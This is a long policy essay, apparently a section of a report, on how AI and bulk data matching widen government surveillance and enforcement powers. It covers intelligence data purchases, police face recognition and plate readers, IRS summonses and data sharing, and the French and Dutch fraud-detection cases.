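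A vendor's limits are weak protection. "Mass surveillance" has no fixed legal meaning, so the company and its customer may define it differently. The company cannot watch what officials do on a classified network, so it mostly has to enforce its terms by training the model to refuse. It can also give in to commercial pressure, as Anthropic did to some extent when it first relaxed its terms for national security work. When eight competitors accept "lawful operational use", one company's refusal only changes which model the government uses. Still, the dispute alerted the public to a use of AI that the Pentagon might otherwise have begun in secret.

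### The rules in force

Intelligence agencies follow a 2024 policy framework for commercially available information, which calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data. It does not list location data, or any other obvious category, as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset qualifies, based on whether it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying details, or more than a minimal volume of activity that reveals someone's pattern of life over an extended period. The agency also decides which safeguards the data needs, such as limits on access, written justifications or deletion of Americans' details.

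These tests depend on what an agency can work out from the data, so a stored dataset's sensitivity can change. An agency might reasonably have decided in 2024 that a collection of anonymous forum posts identified almost nobody. That decision becomes wrong once a model can name a good share of the writers, but Just Security points out that the framework does not address language models. An overseer should ask when an agency last classified each dataset and which tools it had at the time. Datasets also need to be tested together, because the property register and the location data in the nurse's case reveal far more once joined.

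The newest rule on AI itself is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June to replace a Biden administration memorandum. It forbids national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes the head of each agency responsible for compliance. It also requires this accountability to keep pace with "the evolution of AI capabilities". But a ban on unlawful surveillance, like a permission for any lawful use, adds no limits on bought data beyond those already in law. Memorandum 11 also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its language about rights as "lip service".

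The memorandum's rules for vendors are much firmer. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. A model that refused to profile Americans from bought data would arguably break the first rule, so the memorandum discourages the one restriction a vendor could enforce on a classified network.

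Memorandum 11 also ordered a detailed policy on how national security agencies govern AI, including reporting requirements. The policy and a classified annex were due by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the administration has issued the policy. The memorandum directs agencies to review their guidance every year as the technology changes, and that review would be a good time to reclassify old datasets if the policy required it.

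Congress came closest to acting in 2024, when the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with support from both parties. The bill would have stopped federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and it died when that Congress ended. Similar bills, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, were still pending in summer 2026.

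A ban on buying data has an advantage over rules on analysis, because even a better model can't analyze records the agency doesn't have. In the nurse's case, if the ban covered location data from apps, the agency would not have her phone's movements, which tied her name to the clinic, the protest and the forum. It could still buy or collect whatever else needs no warrant, such as her forum posts and the property register. A strong enough model might match the posts to something she had written under her own name.

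## Policing: faces, number plates and cameras

Police forces hold, or can request, many images that they never had to buy. Officers photograph the people they arrest, other government agencies photograph drivers and passport applicants, and roadside cameras record passing cars. Most of the rules for these images date from when an officer needed a name, or many spare hours, to find anything useful in them.

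### Licence and arrest photographs

American states photograph drivers so that an officer can check that a licence belongs to the person showing it. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 limits what licensing departments may do with their records, but lets them share photographs with any government agency "in carrying out its functions". At first the photographs were little help to the police unless they already knew whose they wanted. With face recognition, the police can start with a face and get a name. The software turns the features in a picture into numbers and compares them with the numbers for every stored photograph. It reports a possible match when the similarity score passes a threshold, which the user can usually change.

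The exemption for government agencies still has its 1994 wording. GAO told Congress that by 2019 one FBI unit could search or ask others to search more than 640 million photographs, including licence photographs from 21 states.

A 1984 statute lets police in England and Wales photograph people they arrest. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) acknowledges that the rules on photographs, DNA and fingerprints "have not stood the test of time", because they predate fast and accurate face matching. Statute sets out how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints, but the rules on photographs leave more to police discretion and have no statutory overseer of their own.

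Since 2014, police have had a national tool that compares faces in pictures from CCTV or phones with custody photographs. They now run more than 25,000 searches a month on it. Wilding and Boffey report more than 19 million of these photographs in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. An officer who spent two seconds on each would need about five working years to check them all for one suspect. That much work used to make such searches impractical, which protected people whom police had photographed long ago and had no reason to suspect of anything new.

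A similar limit still protects passport photographs, which the government keeps for 80 years. Police have to ask Home Office staff to search them. The staff may agree only for serious crime, national security or the protection of life, and only after less intrusive methods have failed. The consultation asked whether police systems should be able to search these photographs directly. Direct access would probably increase the number of searches even if Parliament kept the same legal tests, because officers would no longer have to persuade someone in another organisation.

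### Face recognition on immigration officers' phones

In 2025 American immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face in the street with government records. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says in its public list of AI tools, the *AI Use Case Inventory*, that the app is for confirming identities in the field, where officers have limited information. According to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, though one person may appear in many of the images.

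Some of these images come from a system for checking travellers. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* explains that US citizens can decline a face scan when they enter or leave the country. If they agree, the government keeps the photograph only until it has verified their identity. In the street, people cannot decline a scan, and the department will store every photograph for 15 years, including those of citizens, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. This is function creep as well as better capability, because officers inland are using records that the government gathered to check travellers.

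Illinois and Chicago have sued, alleging that officers have used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025. They argue that it exceeds statutory limits on collecting biometric data inside the country (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*). A class action in Maine alleges that agents used their phones to identify people who were observing them, by face and number plate (Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*).

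The department's most recent known policy forbids using a face match as "the sole basis" for enforcement, according to a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025). The coalition accuses Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) of treating a match as definitive proof of immigration status anyway. ICE also had little basis for judging how reliable a match was. The department said ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the app's models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

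A related app could give more than 1,000 local police agencies the same kind of search. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a September 2025 privacy document for the app. A local officer working for ICE would photograph someone and receive a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a code for obtaining more information. According to the document, officers won't know whether the person is a citizen when they take the photograph. ICE's privacy office nevertheless decided that existing privacy assessments, written for other systems, would cover the app for three years unless its collection or use of personal data changed. A local force could therefore identify strangers on the spot without any public assessment of that use.

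### Number plates and street cameras

A police officer in the street needs no warrant to read a number plate. Police may observe what happens in a public place, write it down and keep the record. The Court of Appeal described this power as beyond doubt in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a case about face recognition. When officers did the watching themselves, they recorded a car only if one of them took an interest in it as it passed.

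Number-plate readers photograph every passing vehicle and log the time and place. Several years ago, British police said the national system took about 60 million readings a day, which they keep for up to a year. At that rate, a year's readings come to about 22 billion, or some 500 for each of the country's roughly 40 million licensed vehicles. Officers can look up where a car was recorded months before they became interested in its driver.

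To search by number plate, police need to know the plate. Newer software can search video for a bag, a hat or a vehicle from a description alone. The Home Office gives the example of police searching hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a violent suspect's route, using the colour and style of his jacket. Watching 300 hours at normal speed would take one officer more than seven weeks, so police would do it for a murder but hardly ever for shoplifting. If software can do it in minutes, the time needed no longer limits such searches. The search will also find other people in similar jackets. If one shopper in a thousand wears one, a street with 50,000 visitors will produce about 50 people to rule out.

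The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 defines a surveillance camera system to include number-plate readers, "any other systems" for recording images, and systems for processing or checking what they record. This definition was broad enough to cover face recognition. But the Act requires police only to "have regard to" a code of practice, and breaking the code is not in itself unlawful. If the duties attached to a technology-neutral definition are weak, it can keep a statute up to date but do little to limit police.

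Two Cook County residents sued the Illinois State Police in 2024 over plate readers that they said tracked drivers "without any reason to suspect anyone of anything", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Illinois’ use of cameras that read license plates amounts to ‘dragnet surveillance’* (2024). The Home Office has asked the British public whether its new law should cover searches for clothing and vehicles.

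### Live face recognition and the Bridges case

Police in England and Wales rely on the common law, which is law made by judges, to scan the faces of a crowd. It allows them to obtain and store information for policing purposes, but no Act of Parliament specifically authorises the scanning. South Wales Police began using this common-law power for live face recognition in 2017. Cameras on vans or poles filmed passers-by, software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, and an officer checked any match before colleagues approached the person. Over about 50 deployments, the system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people the police had no interest in.

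Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition. He lost his case in 2019 but won on appeal in August 2020. By the appeal, he accepted that the force had the power to use the system, so the dispute was about the rules for using it. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and allows interference only "in accordance with the law", so the rules must be public and clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

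The force argued that it was doing much the same as taking photographs or using CCTV. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the technology was new and automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of uninvolved people. It found that the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide who went on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. One police document allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

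Two of the restraints described in the judgment are weaker than they look. The system could hold no more than 2,000 watchlist images, but this was a technical limit, so a better product could raise it without a policy decision. The judges also called it crucial that the system deleted unmatched faces almost instantly, but the force kept the ordinary CCTV recording for 31 days, and anyone with a face-search tool could extract the same faces from it. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the force did this, but a rule on deletion needs to cover the recording too.

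Police could fix the defects the court found by publishing better policies themselves. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted one in September 2024. It allows live face recognition in crime hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. Shaun Thompson challenged the policy with Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Police had stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after the system mistook him for his brother. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), finding that its criteria for watchlists, locations and senior approval left no room for arbitrary choices.

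The court did not rule on whether the police were scanning too many people, because the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges refused the claimants' expert evidence on how much of London the cameras could reach, as irrelevant to whether the rules were clear. They also rejected the argument that live face recognition had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*. That may be right for each passer-by, since a scan still takes only a moment. But the Metropolitan Police was now scanning more than three million faces a year, while South Wales Police had scanned about half a million in two years, and a test of whether rules are clear can't measure that growth. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met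 Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reports that the ruling was due to go to appeal.

### The planned British law

The government wants a statute even though the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy without one. The Home Office concluded in its 2025 consultation that the existing law was too complicated to give police the confidence to use face recognition "at significantly greater scale". A resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local policies to understand the basis for the cameras on the high street.

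In November 2026, the Home Office promised a new statutory framework and an independent oversight body in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). According to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will have to base each use on intelligence, keep it proportionate and use only independently tested systems. In extreme cases, the new body could seek an injunction to stop a force from using a tool. The same announcement mentions £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans. The vans may well arrive before the law does, because the government has yet to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

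William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, already oversees police use of biometrics and cameras. He welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and which rules would be in the statute rather than a code. He expects video analytics to "radically evolve the capabilities of traditional surveillance cameras", so a law that covered only faces would not cover much of the growth in what cameras can do.

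The proposed test also depends on what counts as a "wanted" person. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had evidently done nothing that justified an arrest that day. Such checks go beyond finding fugitives, though Parliament might still think them worthwhile.

### What the arrest and error figures show

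The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter of these arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Over 1,000 of the more than 1,400 people arrested since the force began using the technology had been charged or cautioned. These figures are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but they do not show how many of those people police would have caught anyway.

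Police forces compiled all the figures in the table. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the false alerts for London as a whole. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports the false alerts from a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, and its *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports the results in Sussex. The railway figures come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

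| Deployment | Faces scanned | People found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 arrests | 10 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 arrests | 1 |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 61 correct alerts | 0 |
| British Transport Police at London stations | More than 330,000 | None | 1 |

The Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police had almost the same false alert rate, about one in every 300,000 faces. But the Metropolitan Police had one false alert for every 96 arrests, while the British Transport Police had only one alert, which was false. An overseer should therefore check what share of alerts were correct, as well as what share of faces triggered one. None of these figures show how many wanted people walked past undetected. The Home Office also reports that crime in Croydon fell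 by 10.5% from the previous year, but without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was small. Its significance also depends on what proportion of the people scanned were Black. If the software were equally likely to err with anyone, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18 if half the people scanned were Black, and about one time in 600 if 30% were. An earlier laboratory test found no significant bias at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but MCTD, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, warned that fairness depends on the threshold police choose.

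The evidence of bias is much stronger for searches of custody photographs. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the software used on the police database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the test's false positive rates, or how often a search for someone not in the database returns a wrong person. At a lower threshold, this would happen in about 4 of every 10,000 such searches for white subjects, 400 for Asian subjects, 550 for Black subjects and 990 for Black women. A trained operator still has to review the candidates, so the rates don't measure how many innocent people police went on to question.

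Wilding and Boffey found that police forces had known of the bias and successfully lobbied to keep using the system, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. No legislature or regulator had to approve a threshold that made thousands of mistaken candidates more likely. The government has tested a replacement that it describes as free of bias, but forces cannot introduce it until 2027.

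### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo line-up, and police held him for about 30 hours. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a line-up that came directly from one.

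Journalists have documented at least seven similar arrests in the United States. These arrests show that human review can fail, but they aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because police rarely publish how many searches they run and suspects may never learn that software supplied their name. In London, the Metropolitan Police says that none of its false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest. Thompson's case was from the previous year. Officers didn't arrest him, but they threatened to when he declined to give fingerprints.

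### Watching a crowd and looking someone up

The case for police use of these tools starts from what officers have always been free to do. UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* presents it as a thought experiment: nobody would object if a force posted scores of officers with perfect memories at a public event to look out for 800 wanted people, so why shouldn't a computer do the job more cheaply? Better tools also spare officers weeks of watching video, and they could reduce reliance on eyewitnesses, whose mistakes contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA tests later overturned.

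The comparison is fair for live face recognition with a short watchlist, because police choose in advance whom they are looking for and the system, like the officers, ignores everyone else. It fits less well when a van scans thousands of people every day, which no force has enough officers to do. The argument about eyewitnesses is weaker. In Williams's case the software produced the suspect and a person then confirmed the match, so the software did not replace a witness. A search of millions of photographs tends to return people who closely resemble the culprit, and these are the people a witness is most likely to pick by mistake.

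The comparison with an officer watching a street fails for searches of stored images. An officer can follow one or two people and will soon forget the rest. To match what police can do by searching custody photographs, plate readings and recorded video, the officer would have to remember 19 million faces and where every car had been for a year, and answer questions about any of them long afterwards. People can also notice an officer following them, or a van with a sign on it, but not a search of last month's recordings. A drafter can therefore accept the police argument for live cameras and still require a separate justification for each search of stored images, including searches by clothing or vehicle.

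## Tax enforcement: old powers to examine, new powers to find

Tax inspectors can demand records without suspecting anyone of an offence. They have this power because people report their own income, and inspectors could check almost no returns if they first had to prove them false. For most of the past century, inspectors' limited time restricted how much they could use it.

### The power to demand records

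The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gets its main powers from two neighbouring sections of the tax code. Section 7601 requires the Treasury to send officers "from time to time" through each tax district to ask about everyone who may owe tax. The 1954 version required this "to the extent he [the Secretary] deems it practicable", which wrote the practical limit into the statute. As software makes more inquiries practicable, those words permit more of them.

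Section 7602 of the U.S. tax code lets the IRS examine any records that "may be relevant or material" to checking a return, and send a summons, which is a written demand, to whoever holds them. If the recipient refuses, the IRS has to ask a court to enforce the summons.

Courts seldom refuse to enforce an IRS summons. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the IRS wanted to re-examine a Pennsylvania laundry's returns for 1958 and 1959. The usual three-year period for charging more tax had passed, but no time limit applies to fraud. The laundry's president would not hand over the records until the IRS explained why it suspected fraud. The Supreme Court held that the IRS could enforce the summons without probable cause if it showed that it had a legitimate purpose, that the records might be relevant to that purpose, that it did not already have them and that it had followed the required steps.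 An agent's sworn statement is usually enough to show all four.

The IRS can assess tax on a fraudulent return at any time, so it may look for fraud in any return it still holds. It has never had the staff to reread decades of old returns on the chance of finding fraud, but it could use an AI model to do so without any new legal authority.

The code does contain one cap, which Congress added in 1921 after complaints about repeated visits from inspectors. The IRS may inspect a taxpayer's "books of account" only once for each tax year, unless it gives written notice that it needs another inspection. That wording suits in-person inspections, but it probably doesn't stop the IRS from running a new model every month over the bank and employer reports in its own databases.

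### Summonses for people the IRS cannot name

In 1970 a small Kentucky bank sent the Federal Reserve 400 decayed, "paper thin" hundred-dollar bills. The IRS suspected that someone had hidden the money for years to avoid tax, and it summoned the bank's records to find out who. In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed this "John Doe" summons, which names no taxpayer. The Court recognised the danger of "fishing expeditions" but trusted judges to prevent them. Justice Potter Stewart dissented, arguing that judges offer no protection without "a measurable standard" to apply.

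Congress set a standard the next year in response to the ruling, according to a court opinion on Justia. Under section 7609(f), the IRS now needs a judge's permission before it serves a John Doe summons. It must show that it is investigating a particular person or an "ascertainable group or class", that it has a reasonable basis to think they may have broken tax law, and that it can't readily get the information elsewhere. The judge hears only the government's side. In 2019 Congress added that the summons must be "narrowly tailored" to information about the suspected failure to comply.

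These conditions don't limit the size of the class. In the Kentucky case, the class was probably one person, but a class can also be the customers of a large company.

### The Coinbase summons

In November 2016 a judge let the IRS demand records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, on American customers who had traded between 2013 and 2015. The IRS had noticed that Coinbase claimed 5.9 million customers, while only 800 to 900 people a year had filed electronic returns that mentioned bitcoin. An analyst got the second figure by searching a database of returns for 18 terms, such as "BTC", according to the later court order in Tax Notes' *Court Grants Partial Enforcement of IRS Summons Issued to Coinbase* (2017).

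The comparison overstated the problem. Someone who buys bitcoin and keeps it owes no tax on it, and Coinbase operated in 33 countries. The judge accepted the comparison anyway, because the government's burden is "a slight one".

| Stage | Accounts | Records |
|---|---|---|
| First summons, 2016 | Estimates range from 500,000 to more than a million | Nine categories, including full profiles, transactions and correspondence |
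| IRS's narrowed version, 2017 | 14,355, with 8.9 million transactions | Six categories, including passport copies and bitcoin addresses |
| Court order, November 2017 | The same accounts | Name, birth date, address, taxpayer number, transactions and statements |
| Handed over, 2018 | About 13,000 customers | As ordered |

The lower estimate in the first row comes from a letter by congressional committee chairs that Taxgirl describes, and the higher one comes from Roberts (2017) in Fortune. The law firm Steptoe (2018) gives the final number of customers.

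The IRS made most of the reduction itself. After learning that most customers made only small trades, it limited the summons to accounts that had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a year. An agent said the IRS would not have done this if activity had been as high as it expected. Apparently, small accounts did not justify the work of checking them. If software reduces that work, the IRS will have less reason to exclude small accounts next time, and section 7609(f) doesn't require it to exclude them.

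Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley removed passport copies, correspondence and bitcoin addresses from the IRS's demand, which she considered "broader than necessary" at that stage. The IRS first had to see who might owe tax, and could then ask for more about those people. This restored some of the work that the IRS had avoided by demanding records in bulk. In a later case about the exchange Kraken, the government complained that such a phased process would be "extremely burdensome and time-consuming".

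### What matching made possible

The IRS then had to connect the accounts to taxpayers. More than 1,300 had no taxpayer number, according to the government's filing in Tax Notes' *Government Argues IRS John Doe Summons Is Narrowly Tailored* (2021). Without one, the IRS generally looks for three other details that match its databases, such as a birth date, address and phone number. With help from other sources, it identified about 530 more people. Over 750 people who had received more than $100 million from cryptocurrency remained unknown.

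By the end of August 2019, the IRS had sent letters to more than 10,000 cryptocurrency owners. By 2021, the letters had led to over 1,000 amended returns and $13.1 million in tax assessments, according to Tax Notes' *John Doe Summons Needed in Cryptocurrency Investigation, DOJ Says* (2021). That is about $1,300 a letter. One recipient admitted to more than $1.6 million in unreported sales.

Identifying an account can also reveal transactions made elsewhere. Bitcoin users trade under addresses, which are strings of characters, and a public ledger records every payment between them. If Coinbase's records show that a customer withdrew 2.317 bitcoin at a certain minute, an analyst can look for that payment in the ledger, find the receiving address, and follow the money from there. Software can also group addresses that one person seems to control. The Congressional Research Service's *United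 States v. Ahlgren* describes a tax prosecution in which an expert used this "clustering" method to trace the bitcoin of a Coinbase customer who had sold about $3.7 million worth in 2017 and bought a house in Utah.

Judge Corley had refused to give the IRS customers' bitcoin addresses. Seven years later, in *James Harper v. Daniel I. Werfel* (2024), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered it reasonably likely that the summons would expose them anyway, "either directly or by analyzing the transaction data". The IRS denied that it had received any addresses. Refusing an agency a record therefore doesn't necessarily stop it from learning what the record contains. The judge could have protected the addresses by also forbidding the IRS to work them out, at least until it had grounds to suspect a particular customer.

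James Harper, who brought that case, had received one of the letters. He said he had reported all his bitcoin, and the court did not question it. He argued that the IRS had searched his private records without good cause. The First Circuit applied the third-party doctrine and compared his account to an ordinary bank account. In its view, years of financial records reveal far less about someone's life than the phone location data in *Carpenter*. Harper also argued that a demand for thousands of accounts differs from a demand for one. The court replied that a person's expectation of privacy is no stronger when the government is also investigating others.

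Under that reasoning, the number of people a summons covers does not affect whether any one of them has Fourth Amendment protection. The Supreme Court declined to hear Harper's appeal on 30 June 2025 without explanation (InvestmentNews, *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data*, 2025). That left the First Circuit's ruling in place but set no national precedent.

The IRS has used these powers less than it could. In 2024 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) called the agency's civil enforcement on cryptocurrency "mostly indirect and negligible", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Urged to Improve Civil Cryptocurrency Enforcement Efforts* (2024), though criminal investigators had done better. Meanwhile, the number of taxpayers who declared virtual currency transactions rose from about 2.3 million for 2020 to 6.8 million for 2021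 (TIGTA, 2024).

### How the IRS uses AI to choose returns

Section 7602 doesn't specify how the IRS should choose which returns to examine. For decades, the IRS has used statistical scores to help it choose. The scores come from models that learn from past examinations which combinations of entries tended to come with unpaid tax, then look for those combinations in new returns. Because the IRS already holds the returns, it can score them all without a summons or a judge's approval.

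The IRS's inventory listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most were meant to make the agency more efficient or to find fraud and unpaid tax, and 77 were still in development. The total is a poor measure of power, because a chatbot counts the same as a model that selects millions of returns. It is also incomplete, since GAO found that the IRS had left out some uses.

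Outsiders can examine only part of the list. The IRS kept 65 of the 126 uses out of its public reporting because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. The IRS has good reason to hide some details, because a tax cheat who knew what the model flags could avoid it. But the secrecy also prevents honest taxpayers from finding out why the model flagged them.

The IRS is adopting these tools while losing the staff to check them. Money (2026) reports that it has lost nearly a third of its audit staff under the Trump administration, and its former commissioner Danny Werfel says it has begun to "deploy and scale AI for the purposes of tax enforcement". GAO found that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. The IRS may therefore flag many more doubtful returns than it can examine properly. It could then examine only the worst, or send automatic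 letters to everyone whose return was flagged and leave them to prove the model wrong.

*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine its selection models. Without those results, the IRS can't tell whether a high score predicts unpaid tax. But results from the returns it selects provide little information about people it seldom examines, so the IRS also needs to examine some returns at random.

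Who gets audited also depends on what the model is told to look for. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not collect data on race. Much of the difference came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. The paper found that choosing returns by the expected amount of underpaid tax, instead of the likelihood of any error, would shift audits towards richer people and reduce the disparity. The IRS could make that change, or reverse it, without asking Congress.

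### Tax records and deportation

Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax records confidential unless an exception applies. Congress enacted its modern form in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use tax records against political enemies. One exception lets the IRS give another agency certain information for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation.

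Those words describe an officer working on a case. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use the exception for immigration enforcement, and that June ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS matched the list against its files and in August handed over about 47,000 addresses. This matching needs no advanced AI. A computer could do it in one batch, while a clerk spending ten minutes on each name would have needed more than a century. Records gathered to assess tax now help locate people for deportation, so this is function creep as well as growth in capability.

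Judges have disagreed about whether the sharing is legal. In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich in Washington refused to block the agreement because its terms followed the exception, and an appeals court upheld her decision in February 2026. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, of the same trial court, looked instead at what the IRS had done. She halted the sharing in November 2025 and later found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,700 times, mainly by accepting requests without a proper address for the taxpayer. The address requirement limited the sharing only because a judge enforced it, and by then the IRS had already handed over the data.

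A drafter could make the exception harder to stretch by capping the number of people in each request and requiring a named officer to certify the facts of every case. The cap matters more, because a model could write the certificates.

### France: swimming pools and a timed experiment

French homeowners have to tell the tax office when they build a swimming pool, because it raises the taxable value of their property, but some don't. Aerial photographs had long shown the pools, but to find the undeclared ones, inspectors would have had to compare millions of gardens with the tax rolls. In October 2021 the tax office began a trial in nine departments of software that detects pools in the photographs and checks them against property records. By August 2022 the trial had found 20,356 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax, or some €490 each. The government then extended the programme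 to the rest of mainland France.

Early on, in spring 2022, the software had a reported error rate of 30%, partly because it confused pools with solar panels. If that meant that three in ten detections were wrong, the software would have flagged about 8,700 false pools while finding 20,356 real ones. Such mistakes are fairly easy to correct, since an inspector can look at the photograph and the owner can show that there is no pool.

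The government asked Parliament for approval before starting a more intrusive project. The finance law for 2020 allowed the tax and customs authorities, in a three-year experiment, to collect what people post on online platforms and analyse it automatically. They could look for hidden businesses, for example, or for people who falsely claimed to live abroad. The law barred face recognition, set deadlines for deleting data and required the government to report the results to Parliament before the experiment ended.

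In December 2019 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld most of this law. It relied on the law's limits, including its restriction to pages open to anyone. But it struck out the use of the tool against people who had ignored a formal demand to file a tax return. The Council reasoned that the tax office already knew these people had broken the rule, so collecting their posts to detect the offence would invade their privacy for little benefit. An American court applying the *Powell* test asks whether records may be relevant, but the French judges also asked whether the tax office needed such a broad search to detect each offence.

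Parliament extended the experiment in the finance law for 2024 and widened it to pages that require an account to view. The time limit had forced a second vote, and legislators used it to loosen one of the limits the Council had relied on.

### SyRI: a law whose workings nobody could check

The Netherlands also wrote a law for its tool, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked government records to find people likely to be cheating on benefits, tax or labour rules. The law let SyRI combine 17 categories of data, including income, debts, housing and education. Software compared the records with a risk model and reported people as worth investigating. The authorities used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell residents that it had processed their data.

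On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate and important aim. But the government had refused to reveal the risk model or the factors it used, saying that disclosure would help people evade detection. It told the court that SyRI was a fairly simple system that did not use self-learning algorithms. The judges could not verify this, and the legislation allowed more advanced systems. They found the legislation too opaque to show that the intrusion on privacy was justified, and warned that SyRI might discriminate against people in poor areas or with an immigrant background. The government did not appeal.

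The ruling dealt with silent expansion better than most, because the court considered what the law's wording permitted as well as what officials said they were doing. The court did not forbid linking data, so a legislature could try again with a law that let an independent inspector test the model and required officials to tell people when a risk report had led to an investigation. The IRS's hidden list of AI uses raises a similar problem, but American courts have no equivalent general rule that tax-selection systems must be open to checking.

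### Whether finding more tax adds any power

One objection is that finding this tax merely enforces the law, because people always owed it. Congress decided what each person should pay, and nobody has a right to pay less. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Bisceglia*, saying that evasion shifts "heavier burdens to honest taxpayers". The IRS projected that Americans underpaid by $696 billion for 2022, and that it would eventually collect only $90 billion of that. The letters and notices to cryptocurrency owners had led to assessments of about $25 million by 2021, or 0.004% of the $606 billion expected to remain uncollected for 2022.

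The objection is right about the amount owed. The owner of an undeclared pool owes the same tax whether or not a computer found it, and an overseer shouldn't count the extra revenue as a new power. Unlike secret surveillance, tax enforcement usually ends in a bill that the taxpayer can dispute.

But the government's power over people who owe nothing also grows. Harper got a letter although he says he had reported everything. More than 10,000 letters led to just over 1,000 amended returns, and the government did not say how many of the other recipients had done nothing wrong. An innocent person who is examined may have to do weeks of work and pay an accountant. When inspectors could examine few returns, this happened to few people. If a model lets the IRS question ten times as many taxpayers, it will happen to many more, even if the proportion of mistakes stays the same.

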